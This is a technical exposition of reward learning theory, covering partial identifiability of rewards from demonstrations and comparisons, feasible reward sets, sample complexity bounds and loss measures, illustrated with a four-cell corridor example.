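# Formal models of reward learning from partially informative feedback

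## Why feedback often fits many reward functions

Reward learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from data about what a person or other agent is trying to achieve. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a planning algorithm can then search for behaviour with a high total. For many tasks, nobody can write this function by hand. A good driver can demonstrate a lane change, and a reader can pick the better of two summaries, but neither could state the numbers. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) use "reward learning" for the whole family of such problems. Learning a reward function from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning, and learning one from comparisons is called preference-based reinforcement learning or reinforcement learning from human feedback.

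The target reward, r*, is the unknown reward function behind the data. Feedback on r* consists of data and an assumption about how the data relate to r*. Usually many reward functions fit the feedback equally well. If this remains true even with unlimited data of the same kind, r* is only partially identifiable. This matters because two reward functions that fit the same data can have different optimal policies in a new environment.

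The question comes from optimal control theory, where Kalman asked in 1964 whether an observer of an optimal policy could recover the coefficients of the quadratic cost behind it. Russell posed the problem for learning agents in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), he also observed that states and actions alone do not determine the reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. They called the large size of this set "degeneracy" and proposed heuristics to address it. These heuristics favour the reward that best separates the observed policy from worse ones, and a linear program can implement them.

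### The Markov decision process

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts in steps. It has a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, a starting state, a reward function r, and a transition function p, where p(s' | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. Either a horizon H or a discount factor γ determines how far ahead rewards count. The horizon is the number of steps in an episode. The discount factor is between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. With a horizon, these probabilities can also depend on the step.

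In a small example, an agent moves along a corridor of four cells, numbered 0 to 3. It starts in cell 0, and an episode lasts three steps. At each step the agent chooses "right", which moves it to the next cell, or "stay", which leaves it where it is.

A trajectory ω is a sequence of states and actions, and its return is the sum of its rewards:

G(ω; r) = Σ_h r_h(s_h, a_h), with h running from 1 to H.

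The expected return J^π(r; p) of a policy π is the average of G over the trajectories that π produces under the transitions p. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, J*(r; p).

There is a second way to write expected return, and most of the theory of reward learning leans on it. Let d_h^π(s, a) be the probability that an agent following π is in state s and takes action a at step h. These probabilities together form the visitation distribution of π, also known as its occupancy measure. The average reward at step h is each reward times the probability of collecting it, summed over states and actions. Adding up the steps gives

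J^π(r; p) = Σ_h Σ_s Σ_a d_h^π(s, a) · r_h(s, a) = ⟨d^π, r⟩.

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two lists of numbers. With discounting, the entry for (s, a) becomes the sum over t of γ^t times the probability of that pair at time t. Some authors also multiply by (1 − γ) so that the entries sum to one, which only rescales the return.

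In the corridor, the policy that always presses "right" has a visitation distribution with three ones: cell 0 and "right" at step 1, cell 1 and "right" at step 2, and cell 2 and "right" at step 3. Its return is the sum of the three corresponding rewards, whatever their values.

In the formula, d^π captures the environment and the policy, and r captures the preferences. For a fixed policy, expected return is therefore linear in the reward, so the return under the average of two rewards is the average of the two returns. A policy π does at least as well as π' exactly when ⟨d^π − d^π', r⟩ ≥ 0, which is a linear inequality in the unknown r. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, write planning as a linear program that maximises the inner product over all the visitation distributions that the transitions permit. The best achievable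 return J* is a maximum of linear functions of r, so it is convex in r rather than linear.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and behavioural models

Demonstrations record the states an agent passed through and the actions it took. In a comparison, a person says which of two trajectories is better. Neither kind of feedback contains the values of r*, so a learner needs a behavioural model, an assumed relation between a person's reward and what that person does or says. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe three such models as standard for demonstrations.

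The oldest assumption is that the demonstrator's policy π^E is optimal under the true reward r*, meaning J^(π^E)(r*; p) = J*(r*; p). This assumption is simple, but people make mistakes, and a single clear mistake is enough to rule out the true reward.

The Boltzmann-rational model allows for mistakes. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The demonstrator chooses by a softmax over these values:

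π(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b)).

Every action has some chance of being chosen, and better actions are more likely to be chosen. The inverse temperature, β > 0, controls how noisy the choices are. They are almost random when β is near zero and approach optimal choices as β grows.

The soft-optimal model, or maximum causal entropy model, has noise for a different reason. Here the demonstrator maximises the expected sum of rewards plus 1/β times the entropy of the policy at each step, where entropy measures how random a choice is. The solution has the same softmax form, but with Q* replaced by a "soft" value that satisfies

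Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ (1/β) log Σ_b exp(β Q_soft(s', b)) ],

where E averages over the next state s', and γ = 1 in an episode with a horizon. A Boltzmann-rational agent evaluates an action as though it would behave perfectly afterwards. A soft-optimal agent takes its own later randomness into account. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a route with several changes that is slightly faster if no connection fails. An optimal agent may take the changes, while someone who knows they sometimes miss trains has reason to go direct.

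Economists derived the same formula from dynamic discrete choice models, in which the agent maximises exactly but its payoffs include random shocks that the observer does not see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the two accounts yield the same policy when the shocks follow a suitably scaled Gumbel distribution, so an observer cannot tell which account is correct from states and actions alone.

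For comparisons the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that a person prefers trajectory ω1 to ω2 is

exp(β G(ω1; r*)) / [ exp(β G(ω1; r*)) + exp(β G(ω2; r*)) ].

Errors are common when the two returns are close and rare when they are far apart. The log-odds equal β times the difference in return. But people may not judge by summed reward. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites a rival model by Knox and colleagues, in which people judge by regret, meaning how far behaviour falls short of the best available, and notes that this model makes rewards easier to identify.

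### Three explanations of one walk

Suppose the agent in the corridor presses "right" three times, and then the episode ends. Its reward function may be r_cell, which gives 1 whenever a step ends in cell 3, or r_press, which gives 1 for each press of "right", wherever it leads. It may also be the zero reward r_0, under which the agent is indifferent to everything.

All three reward functions fit the demonstration under the optimality model. Three presses earn 1 under r_cell and 3 under r_press, the maximum in each case. Under r_0 every policy earns 0, so every policy is optimal. Any constant reward, in the corridor or elsewhere, makes all actions equally good and so fits any demonstration. Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and sum to one, which prevents rescaling but still allows a constant reward.

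The noisy models give probabilities instead of a yes or no, and the table lists these for β = 1. The middle columns show the probability that the agent makes all three presses. The last column shows the probability that a person with this reward prefers the walk to an episode of three "stay" actions.

| Reward | Three presses optimal? | Boltzmann-rational | Soft-optimal | Bradley-Terry preference |
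|---|---|---|---|---|
| r_cell | yes | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| r_press | yes | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| r_0 | yes | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.50 |

The r_cell row shows how much the behavioural model matters. A Boltzmann-rational agent that values cell 3 makes the first press with probability 0.73, because it assumes its next two presses will be perfect. A soft-optimal agent with the same reward makes it with probability only 0.59, because it takes into account that it may well slip later and miss the cell anyway.

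This ambiguity matters because the three rewards do not all lead to the same behaviour in every environment. In a longer corridor of six cells, with the episode extended to five steps, an agent that values cell 3 presses three times and stays there, for a return of 3 under r_cell. An agent that values pressing continues to the far end. Its return under r_cell is 1, because only one of its steps ends in cell 3.

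### Ambiguity that more data cannot remove

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same constant c > 0. This also multiplies all returns by c, so the ranking of policies does not change.

Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s', where Φ is any function of the state. Over an infinite trajectory, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, so every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount.

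Episodes that end need more care, because Φ at the last state does not cancel either. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the standard remedy is to set Φ to zero wherever an episode ends. Without this, shaping can change which policies are optimal. In the corridor, with γ = 1 and Φ equal to the cell number, shaping r_0 produces exactly r_press, but every policy is optimal under r_0 and only one is optimal under r_press. A proper shaping of r_cell would add a bonus of 1 for reaching cell 1 on the first press and a penalty of 1 for the next action, whatever it is. The return of every full episode is then unchanged, and so is every figure in the r_cell row of the table.

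More samples can separate some reward functions but not others. Consider a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1. One walk of three presses is about three times as probable under r_cell as under r_0, which is weak evidence, but a few dozen episodes would leave little doubt. The same walk is equally probable under r_cell and r_press, but the agent's mistakes help distinguish them. If it stays put at the first step, it can no longer reach cell 3. From then on, an agent that values the cell presses "right" half the time, while one that values pressing does so 73% of the time, so enough episodes would separate these two as well. However, no number of episodes can separate r_cell from its shaped copy.

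Cao and colleagues split the task along this line. An observer can estimate the policy by counting: the fraction of visits to s in which the agent takes action a converges to π(a | s), as long as the agent keeps returning to every state. Getting from the policy to the reward is a separate step, and better counting does nothing for it. For a soft-optimal agent with discounting, they prove that the rewards that produce a given π are exactly those of the form

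r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s' p(s' | s, a) v(s'),

where v can be any function of the state. Setting v to zero shows that the logarithm of the policy, suitably scaled, is itself a reward that fits. Any two solutions differ by a potential shaping, averaged over the next state. A count of unknowns leads to the same place. With n states and k actions the reward has nk entries, while the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n numbers open, one for each state. The reason is that an action's value combines the immediate reward with the worth of what follows, and behaviour reflects only the sum. As Kang points out, two rewards with the same policy generate data with the same distribution, so no estimator that works from those data can distinguish them.

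*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which reward functions still fit when the feedback is comparisons, the data is unlimited and β is known. If people compare whole trajectories from the starting state under the Bradley-Terry model, the observer cannot rule out shaped copies of the reward, just as with demonstrations. If they can also compare fragments of any length, the observer can recover the reward of every transition that can occur. In the corridor, a question about the first step alone would distinguish r_cell from its shaped copy, because a person with the shaped reward prefers "right" to "stay" 73% of the time, while a person with r_cell is indifferent. When β is unknown, the observer again cannot recover the scale of the reward, since doubling β has the same effect on the choices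 as doubling r.

Noise can make a person's comparisons more informative. A person who never errs reveals only which of two trajectories is better, but if they err as the Bradley-Terry model describes, their error rate also shows how much better it is. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends on the exact form of the noise and on having enough data that each pair is compared many times.

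## Representing feedback as a set of possible rewards

Lazzati and Metelli put demonstrations, comparisons and other kinds of feedback into one form. A piece of feedback f relates something the learner knows, such as a policy or a pair of trajectories, to the target reward r*, and must be equivalent to a constraint r* ∈ R_f, where R_f is a set of reward functions. For example, if a demonstrator's policy π^E is optimal, R_f is the set of rewards under which π^E has the highest expected return. The form also covers much less conventional feedback, such as a report that the reward of a pair (s, a) is 80% of the return of a trajectory ω, which gives R_f = {r : r(s, a) = 0.8 · G(ω; r)}.

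When there are several pieces of feedback F = {f_1, f_2, …}, the target reward must lie in all of their sets. The feasible set is therefore the intersection

R_F = R_f1 ∩ R_f2 ∩ …

New feedback can shrink R_F or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it. Rewards must also stay within a fixed range, usually [0, 1] or [−1, 1], because otherwise multiplying a reward by a large constant could make any difference in return arbitrarily large.

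The table lists the main kinds of feedback and the shape of the set of possible rewards for each, before the set is restricted to the allowed range. Here q is the probability that a person prefers the first trajectory or policy to the second.

| Feedback | Rewards in the set | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Hard trajectory comparison | G(ω1; r) ≤ G(ω2; r) | half-space |
| Trajectory comparison with known q | G(ω1; r) − G(ω2; r) = (1/β) log(q/(1 − q)) | hyperplane |
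| Hard policy comparison | J^π1(r; p) ≤ J^π2(r; p) | half-space |
| Policy comparison with known q | J^π1(r; p) − J^π2(r; p) = (1/β) log(q/(1 − q)) | hyperplane |
| Optimal demonstrator | J^πE(r; p) = J*(r; p) | convex cone |
| t-suboptimal demonstrator | J^πE(r; p) ≥ J*(r; p) − t | convex set |
| Soft-optimal demonstrator | π^E is the soft-optimal policy for r | affine set |

These shapes are easy to draw for the corridor if the reward depends on only two things. Let x be the value of ending a step in cell 3 and y the value of each press of "right", so that r = x · r_cell + y · r_press. Each such reward is a point (x, y) in the plane, with r_cell at (1, 0), r_press at (0, 1) and r_0 at (0, 0). The walk of three presses returns x + 3y. An episode with k < 3 presses never reaches cell 3 and returns ky.

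### Comparisons of trajectories and policies

Suppose a person prefers the walk to an episode of three "stay" actions. If the person never errs, the possible rewards satisfy x + 3y ≥ 0, a half-plane whose boundary passes through r_0. In general, a hard comparison in which trajectory ω2 is preferred to ω1 gives the half-space ⟨d^ω2 − d^ω1, r⟩ ≥ 0, where d^ω has a one for each state-action-step triple on trajectory ω and zeros elsewhere.

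If the person follows the Bradley-Terry model and the learner knows q, the log-odds determine the exact difference in return. The set of possible rewards is then a hyperplane instead of a half-space, so it has one dimension fewer than the space of rewards. With β = 1 and a 73% chance of preferring the walk, the set is the line x + 3y = 1. The line contains r_cell but does not contain r_press or r_0, although the hard comparison allowed all three. In practice, the learner has to estimate q from repeated answers. If 73 answers out of 100 favour the walk, a 95% confidence interval for q widens the line to a band where x + 3y is between about 0.6 and 1.5.

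Lazzati and Metelli also introduce policy comparisons, where a person judges how two agents behave in general. In their example, a third party watches recordings of two drivers and says who drives better. The learner must infer the judge's reward, which may be quite different from the drivers' own goals. The set of possible rewards is again a half-space or a hyperplane, but it is defined by the visitation distributions of the two policies instead of by two trajectories. The learner must usually estimate these distributions from recordings.

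A policy comparison can distinguish rewards that no trajectory comparison can. Suppose one agent in the corridor flips a fair coin at each step to decide whether to press, while another presses once and then stays. The coin-flipper presses 1.5 times on average and reaches cell 3 one time in eight, so its expected return is x/8 + 1.5y. The other agent's return is y. If a person prefers the coin-flipper, then x + 4y ≥ 0. Comparisons between single trajectories can only give boundaries at y = 0, x + y = 0, x + 2y = 0 or x + 3y = 0.

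### Optimal and suboptimal demonstrators

For an optimal demonstrator, the walk must be at least as good as every alternative, so x + 3y ≥ 0, x + 2y ≥ 0 and x + y ≥ 0. These inequalities define a wedge with its tip at r_0. If the agent dislikes pressing, its reward function is in the wedge when the reward for cell 3 at least makes up for three presses. If it dislikes cell 3, its reward function is in the wedge when it likes a press at least as much as it dislikes the cell. Adding the comparison with q = 0.73 leaves the part of the line x + 3y = 1 inside the wedge. If x can be at most 1, this is a segment from r_cell to (−0.5, 0.5), where the agent likes pressing and dislikes cell 3.

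A t-suboptimal demonstrator loses at most t in expected return compared with the best policy. Each of the three inequalities then has −t on the right instead of zero. In general, the set of rewards that fit the demonstration is convex, because J*(r; p) is convex in r and the demonstrator's return is linear in r, which makes their difference convex. t is meaningful only relative to the range of the rewards. With t = 0.5, the point (−0.1, −0.1) fits the walk even though walking is the worst thing this agent can do, because the rewards are so small that walking loses at most 0.5.

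*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) also considers a demonstrator whose loss lies between two known values, L and U. When L is above zero, the set of possible rewards need not be convex. Suppose an agent cares only about pressing, presses once and then stays, and its loss is known to be between 0.5 and 1. It may like pressing and have stopped too early, in which case y is between 0.25 and 0.5, or it may dislike pressing and have pressed by mistake, in which case y is between −1 and −0.5. No value between these two intervals fits.

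Checking optimality against every policy separately is hopeless in larger environments, since an environment with n states and k actions has k^n deterministic policies. Kim and colleagues use the duality of linear programming to avoid this. In the discounted setting with starting state s_0, a reward r makes π^E optimal exactly when some function v of the state satisfies

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s' p(s' | s, a) v(s') for every s and a,

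v(s_0) = ⟨d^πE, r⟩.

The inequalities imply that v is at least the optimal value in every state, so v(s_0) is an upper bound on what any policy can achieve. The equation means that the demonstrator reaches this bound. Conversely, if the demonstrator is optimal, the optimal values satisfy both conditions. For a t-suboptimal demonstrator, the equation relaxes to v(s_0) − ⟨d^πE, r⟩ ≤ t.

These conditions are linear in r and v together, so a standard solver can search the feasible set or find its extremes. With 25 states and 4 actions, the solver handles 100 inequalities and 25 extra unknowns, while there are about 10^15 deterministic policies.

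Geometrically, the visitation distributions that the transitions permit form a polytope, and planning for a reward r means finding the point furthest in the direction r. The rewards that make d^πE optimal are the directions in which no point of the polytope lies further out than d^πE, and they form the normal cone at d^πE. This cone is wide at a corner of the polytope. If an optimal demonstrator mixes several policies, d^πE lies on an edge or a face, where the cone is narrower because the reward must make every policy in the mixture optimal.

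### Soft-optimal demonstrators

The formula that Cao and colleagues proved for a soft-optimal agent with discounting has a counterpart with a horizon H, which follows from the definition of the policy. Write V_h(s) for the soft value of a state, (1/β) log Σ_b exp(β Q_h(s, b)), and set V to zero after the last step. Then

Q_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + Σ_s' p(s' | s, a) V_(h+1)(s').

The policy is the softmax of Q_h, whose denominator is exp(β V_h(s)), so

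π_h(a | s) = exp(β [Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s)]).

Taking logarithms gives (1/β) log π_h(a | s) = Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s). Substituting the definition of Q_h and solving for the reward gives

r_h(s, a) = (1/β) log π_h(a | s) + V_h(s) − Σ_s' p(s' | s, a) V_(h+1)(s').

Every reward that fits must therefore have this form, with V equal to the reward's own soft value. Conversely, any choice of V works. To see this, let v_1, …, v_H be any functions of the state, let v_(H+1) be zero, and define r by the formula with v in place of V. At the last step, Q_H(s, a) is (1/β) log π_H(a | s) + v_H(s). The probabilities π_H(a | s) sum to one, so the soft value is v_H(s) and the softmax returns π_H. The same calculation then applies to step H − 1, and so on back to the first step.

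Adding every possible shaping term to one fixed reward gives an affine set, meaning a shifted linear subspace. With a finite horizon, the shaping term has one free number for each state and step, so in the corridor the set has 12 dimensions within a 24-dimensional reward space. The set meets the plane of rewards x · r_cell + y · r_press at a single point, because adding a nonzero shaping term to a reward in that plane takes it out of the plane.

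An optimal demonstrator leads to a similar formula. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, showed that all rewards that make π^E optimal in every state have an explicit form, which with a horizon reads

r_h(s, a) = −A_h(s, a) + v_h(s) − Σ_s' p(s' | s, a) v_(h+1)(s').

Here A_h(s, a) is zero for the actions the demonstrator takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. An optimal demonstrator's choices show only that the untaken actions are no better than the ones it took, whereas a soft-optimal demonstrator's choice frequencies determine the corresponding term exactly.

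This explicit form assumes that the demonstrator would act optimally even in states it never visits. The definition in the table compares returns from the starting state, so it constrains behaviour only in states the demonstrator visits. For example, the walker in the corridor is never in cell 0 at step 2, so the table's definition does not require it to choose well there.

### Reward-rational choice

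Another general treatment of feedback gives probabilities instead of sets. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, model every kind of feedback as a noisy choice from a set of options C. A grounding function ψ maps each option to a trajectory, and the person chooses option c with probability

P(c | r) = exp(β G(ψ(c); r)) / Σ_c' exp(β G(ψ(c'); r)),

where the sum runs over all options in C. If an option corresponds to a distribution over trajectories, its average return takes the place of G.

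The options in a comparison are the two trajectories being compared, while the options in a demonstration are all the trajectories the person could have produced. The corridor has eight possible trajectories, so the walk has probability e/(e + 7) = 0.28 under r_cell with β = 1. This equals the soft-optimal probability, as it always does when transitions are deterministic.

The options a person chooses from are often implicit. Someone who switches a robot off, for example, could have left it running. Jeon and colleagues map switching it off to the trajectory in which the robot stops where it is, and leaving it running to the trajectory it was about to follow. They map an instruction to avoid a rug to all the trajectories that stay off it, each equally likely, and a punishment to the behaviour the person had expected to see, because experiments show that people reward and punish relative to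 their expectations. The learner has to guess the implicit options, and a wrong guess can make its inference about the reward worse.

As β grows, the probability of choosing anything but the best option goes to zero, and the model reduces to the constraint G(ψ(c); r) ≥ G(ψ(c'); r) for every other option c'. Many of the sets above are therefore limiting cases of reward-rational choice. For finite β, Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of all the observed choices, using a separate β for each kind of feedback if necessary. This product is the likelihood of the data under a given reward, and Bayesian inference combines it with a prior over rewards.

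A likelihood can express weak evidence. Suppose the agent in the corridor is about to press three times, and a person switches it off after the first press. Treated as a hard constraint, this means y ≥ x + 3y, which immediately rules out r_cell and r_press and leaves r_0. With a likelihood and β = 1, switching off has probability 0.27 under r_cell, 0.12 under r_press and 0.50 under r_0. If the three rewards were equally plausible beforehand, they now have probabilities of about 0.30, 0.13 and 0.56. r_0 is now the most probable, but a few more observations could easily reverse this.

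Conflicting answers also cause problems for hard constraints. If a person prefers the walk to three "stay" actions nine times out of ten, nine answers require x + 3y ≥ 0 and the other requires x + 3y ≤ 0. Their intersection is the line x + 3y = 0, where the person is indifferent, and an even split would give the same line. If each answer implied a strict preference, the intersection would be empty. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, the likelihood peaks at x + 3y = log 9 ≈ 2.2. A set can represent such answers, but only if the learner adds slack to the constraints or treats the ten answers together as one estimate of q.

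A set of possible rewards can represent feedback that is not a choice among options. The report that one reward is 80% of a trajectory's return gives a precise equation, but it was not chosen from any obvious set of options, and it does not determine how probable the report would be if the equation were false. Similarly, the bound on a t-suboptimal demonstrator limits the total size of the mistakes without specifying how often each one occurs. Defining a likelihood for such statements requires a noise model, and the choice of noise model affects the answer.

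The two formalisms also support different conclusions. If every constraint is true, R_F contains r*, so any guarantee that a learner can make for every reward in the set also holds for r*. A likelihood with finite β gives the data nonzero probability under every reward, so it rules none out. The learner can discard rewards whose likelihood is below some threshold, but it must choose the threshold, and r* may be among the rewards it discards.

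### Estimating the set from finite data

The reward sets for demonstrators and policy comparisons depend on policies and transition probabilities that the learner usually has to estimate. Estimation errors shift the boundaries of these sets, adding to any uncertainty from partial identifiability.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the error by the Hausdorff distance between the true set R and the estimated set R̂:

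max { sup_(r∈R) inf_(r̂∈R̂) d(r, r̂), sup_(r̂∈R̂) inf_(r∈R) d(r, r̂) }.

Here d(r, r̂) is the largest difference between corresponding entries of the two rewards. The first part is large when some true candidate has no close match in the estimate. The second is large when the estimate contains a reward far from every true candidate. Without the second part, a learner could get a perfect score by returning every possible reward. If the Hausdorff distance is ε, then for any reward in one set, planning with some reward in the other gives a policy whose return is worse by at most an amount proportional to Hε.

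The same work proves that the distance shrinks as errors decrease in the transition probabilities and in the set of actions the demonstrator takes. If the demonstrator is optimal, it matters only which actions it takes, not how often, because any action it takes with positive probability must be optimal.

This continuity can fail when a learner restricts the rewards further. Suppose the demonstrator's action leads to the first of two states with probability slightly above one half, while the alternative action leads to each state with equal probability. If rewards depend only on the state, the first state must be at least as good as the second. But if the learner estimates the probability as slightly below one half, this ranking reverses. Metelli and colleagues show that the estimated set of rewards is then at least 1 away from the true set, however small the error. If rewards can also depend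 on the action, a small bonus for the demonstrator's action can compensate for the error. Metelli and colleagues also found similar jumps when rewards must be the same at every step. Requiring the demonstrator's actions to be better than the alternatives by a fixed margin can even leave the estimated set empty.

The first bound on the amount of data needed came from the 2021 work by Metelli and colleagues. The learner can query any state and action, see a random next state and learn what a deterministic demonstrator would do. It spreads its queries evenly. To achieve accuracy ε in the optimal action values of a target environment with discount factor γ', it needs at most about

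γ² R_max² |S| |A| / [(1 − γ')² (1 − γ)² ε²]

queries, up to constants and logarithmic factors, where R_max is the largest possible reward. The authors also tested a method called TRAVEL, which directs queries to the states and actions that matter most for the target environment. In a chain of six states with ten actions, it learned a reward with near-optimal performance from less than half the samples that even sampling needed.

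The 2021 work had no lower bound, so it remained unclear how much of this cost was unavoidable. The 2023 paper answered the question for the Hausdorff distance in problems with a horizon. Any algorithm that achieves accuracy ε with probability 1 − δ needs, in the worst case, a number of samples of order

H³ |S| |A| (|S| + log(1/δ)) / ε².

Uniform sampling matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. The factor H³ becomes H² if the transition probabilities are the same at every step. With the constants from the proof, an environment with 100 states, 4 actions and 12 steps can require about 1.5 million samples for an accuracy of 0.1, even at the lowest confidence the theorem covers and with the demonstrator's policy already known.

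The number of states appears twice in this expression but only once in the 2021 bound. The 2021 bound covers one fixed reward from each set and how closely the other set can match it. The Hausdorff distance covers all rewards at once, so the estimated transition probabilities must give accurate averages for every possible value function, which is harder than getting one average right.

The amount of data needed also depends on the setting. When the learner has only recorded data, *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) cites an upper bound of order H⁴ |S|² C*/ε² for a closely related problem, where C* grows when the recordings cover the relevant states and actions poorly. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), adding suboptimal demonstrators to an optimal one makes the set of possible rewards statistically harder to estimate.

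### Scoring rewards in large state spaces

A driving task may have millions of states or a continuum of them, so a method is impractical if the number of samples it needs grows with the number of states, |S|. Ordinary reinforcement learning can avoid this growth in a linear Markov decision process, where transition probabilities and rewards are linear functions of d known features of each state and action. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) proved in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that estimating the feasible set under the same assumption still requires, in the worst case, at least about |S| samples of the demonstrator's behaviour.

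The proof in *Reward Compatibility* needs only a one-step problem with two actions. The first action earns an unknown reward θ between −1 and 1, which is the same in every state, and the second always earns zero. If the demonstrator takes the first action everywhere, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If the demonstrator takes the second action in just one state and the first everywhere else, both actions must be optimal, so θ must be zero. A learner that has not observed every state cannot tell which of these sets is correct. The 2024 paper shows that this difficulty disappears if the demonstrator's policy is known.

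To get around this, Lazzati and colleagues score individual rewards by how suboptimal they make the demonstrator. The score, which they call (non)compatibility, is

C(r) = J*(r; p) − J^πE(r; p).

If a reward r is in the feasible set of an optimal demonstrator, its score C(r) is zero. The rewards with C(r) ≤ t are exactly the feasible set of a t-suboptimal demonstrator. In the one-step problem with equally likely states, consider the reward with θ = 1. If the demonstrator deviates in one state out of 1,000, the feasible set shrinks to a single point, but the score of this reward only rises from 0 to 0.001. The learner can therefore overlook rare states without making a large error in the score.

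The 2024 paper's algorithm, CATY-IRL, first explores the environment without a reward. Given a candidate reward, it estimates J* from the exploration data and J^πE from the demonstrations, and accepts the reward if the difference is below a threshold Δ. In linear environments it needs about H³d/ε² demonstrations and H⁵d²/ε² exploration episodes, ignoring constants, logarithms and the dependence on δ. Neither number depends on |S|. If Δ = ε, then with high probability the algorithm accepts every reward in the feasible set and no reward with a score above 2ε. The paper proves these guarantees but does not test the algorithm experimentally. The 2025 paper extends the method to suboptimal demonstrators and, for finite state spaces, to recorded data.

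Another objection to feasible sets is that no practical algorithm can output one, since it contains infinitely many rewards. This objection is weaker in small environments, where the linear program of Kim and colleagues describes the whole set with finitely many inequalities. CATY-IRL solves a narrower problem, since it only judges rewards that someone supplies.

The score also does not resolve the original ambiguity. In an example from the 2024 paper, a diner values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and a soup at −1, and so always eats the muffin. Two other rewards both score 0.01. The first, which assigns 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and −1 to the soup, describes the diner well. The second assigns 0.99 to the muffin, −1 to the cake and 1 to the soup, so a planner using it will serve soup if the muffins run out, even though the diner likes soup least.

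## Measuring how well a learned reward serves its purpose

Telling the diner's two wrong rewards apart requires knowing what the reward is for. Lazzati and Metelli therefore describe an application g by a set Z_g of objects that the learner could deploy and a loss L_g(r, z), the harm from deploying object z if r were the target reward. The aim is to choose the z in Z_g that minimizes L_g(r*, z).

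| Application | Deployed object z | Loss L_g(r, z) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a policy π' | policy | absolute difference between J^π'(r; p) and J^z(r; p) |
| Planning under transitions p' | policy | J*(r; p') − J^z(r; p') |
| Constrained planning | policy with expected cost at most k | highest J^π(r; p) among the allowed policies − J^z(r; p) |
| Predicting a trajectory preference | number | absolute difference between z and G(ω1; r) − G(ω2; r) |
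| Predicting a policy preference | number | absolute difference between z and J^π1(r; p) − J^π2(r; p) |
| Recovering the reward | reward function | Euclidean distance between z and r |

The planning loss is the regret of the deployed policy. Unlike the planning loss, the imitation loss also penalises a policy for doing better than the one it imitates. Suppose the target is r_cell and the imitated agent presses once and then stays. That agent earns 0, while a policy that always presses earns 1, so always pressing has an imitation loss of 1 and a planning loss of 0.

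In constrained planning, regret compares a policy only with policies that stay within the budget. Suppose each press in the corridor costs 1 and the expected cost may be at most 2. Under r_cell, the best allowed policy presses three times with probability 2/3 and otherwise stays in cell 0, for an expected return of 2/3. A policy that always presses twice never reaches cell 3, so its return is 0 and its regret is 2/3.

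For the preference applications, the learner predicts both the direction and strength of a preference. The walk's return exceeds that of three "stay" actions by 1 under r_cell, 3 under r_press and 0 under r_0. A prediction of 1.5 therefore has a loss of 0.5 if the target is r_cell, and 1.5 if it is r_press or r_0.

### Why the loss covers every reward

Only L_g(r*, z) measures actual harm, but the learner cannot compute it without knowing the target r*. It can compute L_g(r, z) for each candidate r in the feasible set, which contains r* if the feedback model is right. The table shows the planning losses in the longer corridor, which has six cells and five steps.

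| If the target is | Press three times, then stay | Press at every step | Press three times, stay, press |
|---|---|---|---|
| r_cell | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| r_press | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| r_0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More feedback can eliminate rows, and the learner has to choose a column. The worst-case rule compares columns by their largest entry, and the average rule by their weighted mean.

Both comparisons depend on the range allowed for rewards. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives a constrained-planning problem in which every allowed policy has an infinite worst-case loss if rewards are unbounded. The example uses rewards that make all policies optimal in the demonstrator's environment, so these rewards fit the demonstrations at any scale. In the new environment, the same rewards make some policies better than others, and the gap between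 policies grows as the rewards are scaled up.

### The planning loss is not a distance

Often a learner hands over a reward r̂ and leaves the planning to someone else. The loss then compares two rewards:

L_PL(r, r̂) = J*(r; p') − min J^π(r; p'),

where the minimum is over all policies π that are optimal for r̂ under p'. It covers the case where several policies are optimal for r̂ and the planner happens to pick the worst of them.

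Lazzati and Metelli prove that L_PL, which compares r and r̂, is a premetric, meaning that it is never negative and is zero between a reward and itself. They also give examples showing that it lacks the other properties of a metric, the usual mathematical notion of distance. It can be zero between different rewards, it is not symmetric, and it can violate the triangle inequality, d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c). L_PL is therefore not a pseudometric either, since a pseudometric can be zero between different points but must have the other properties of a metric.

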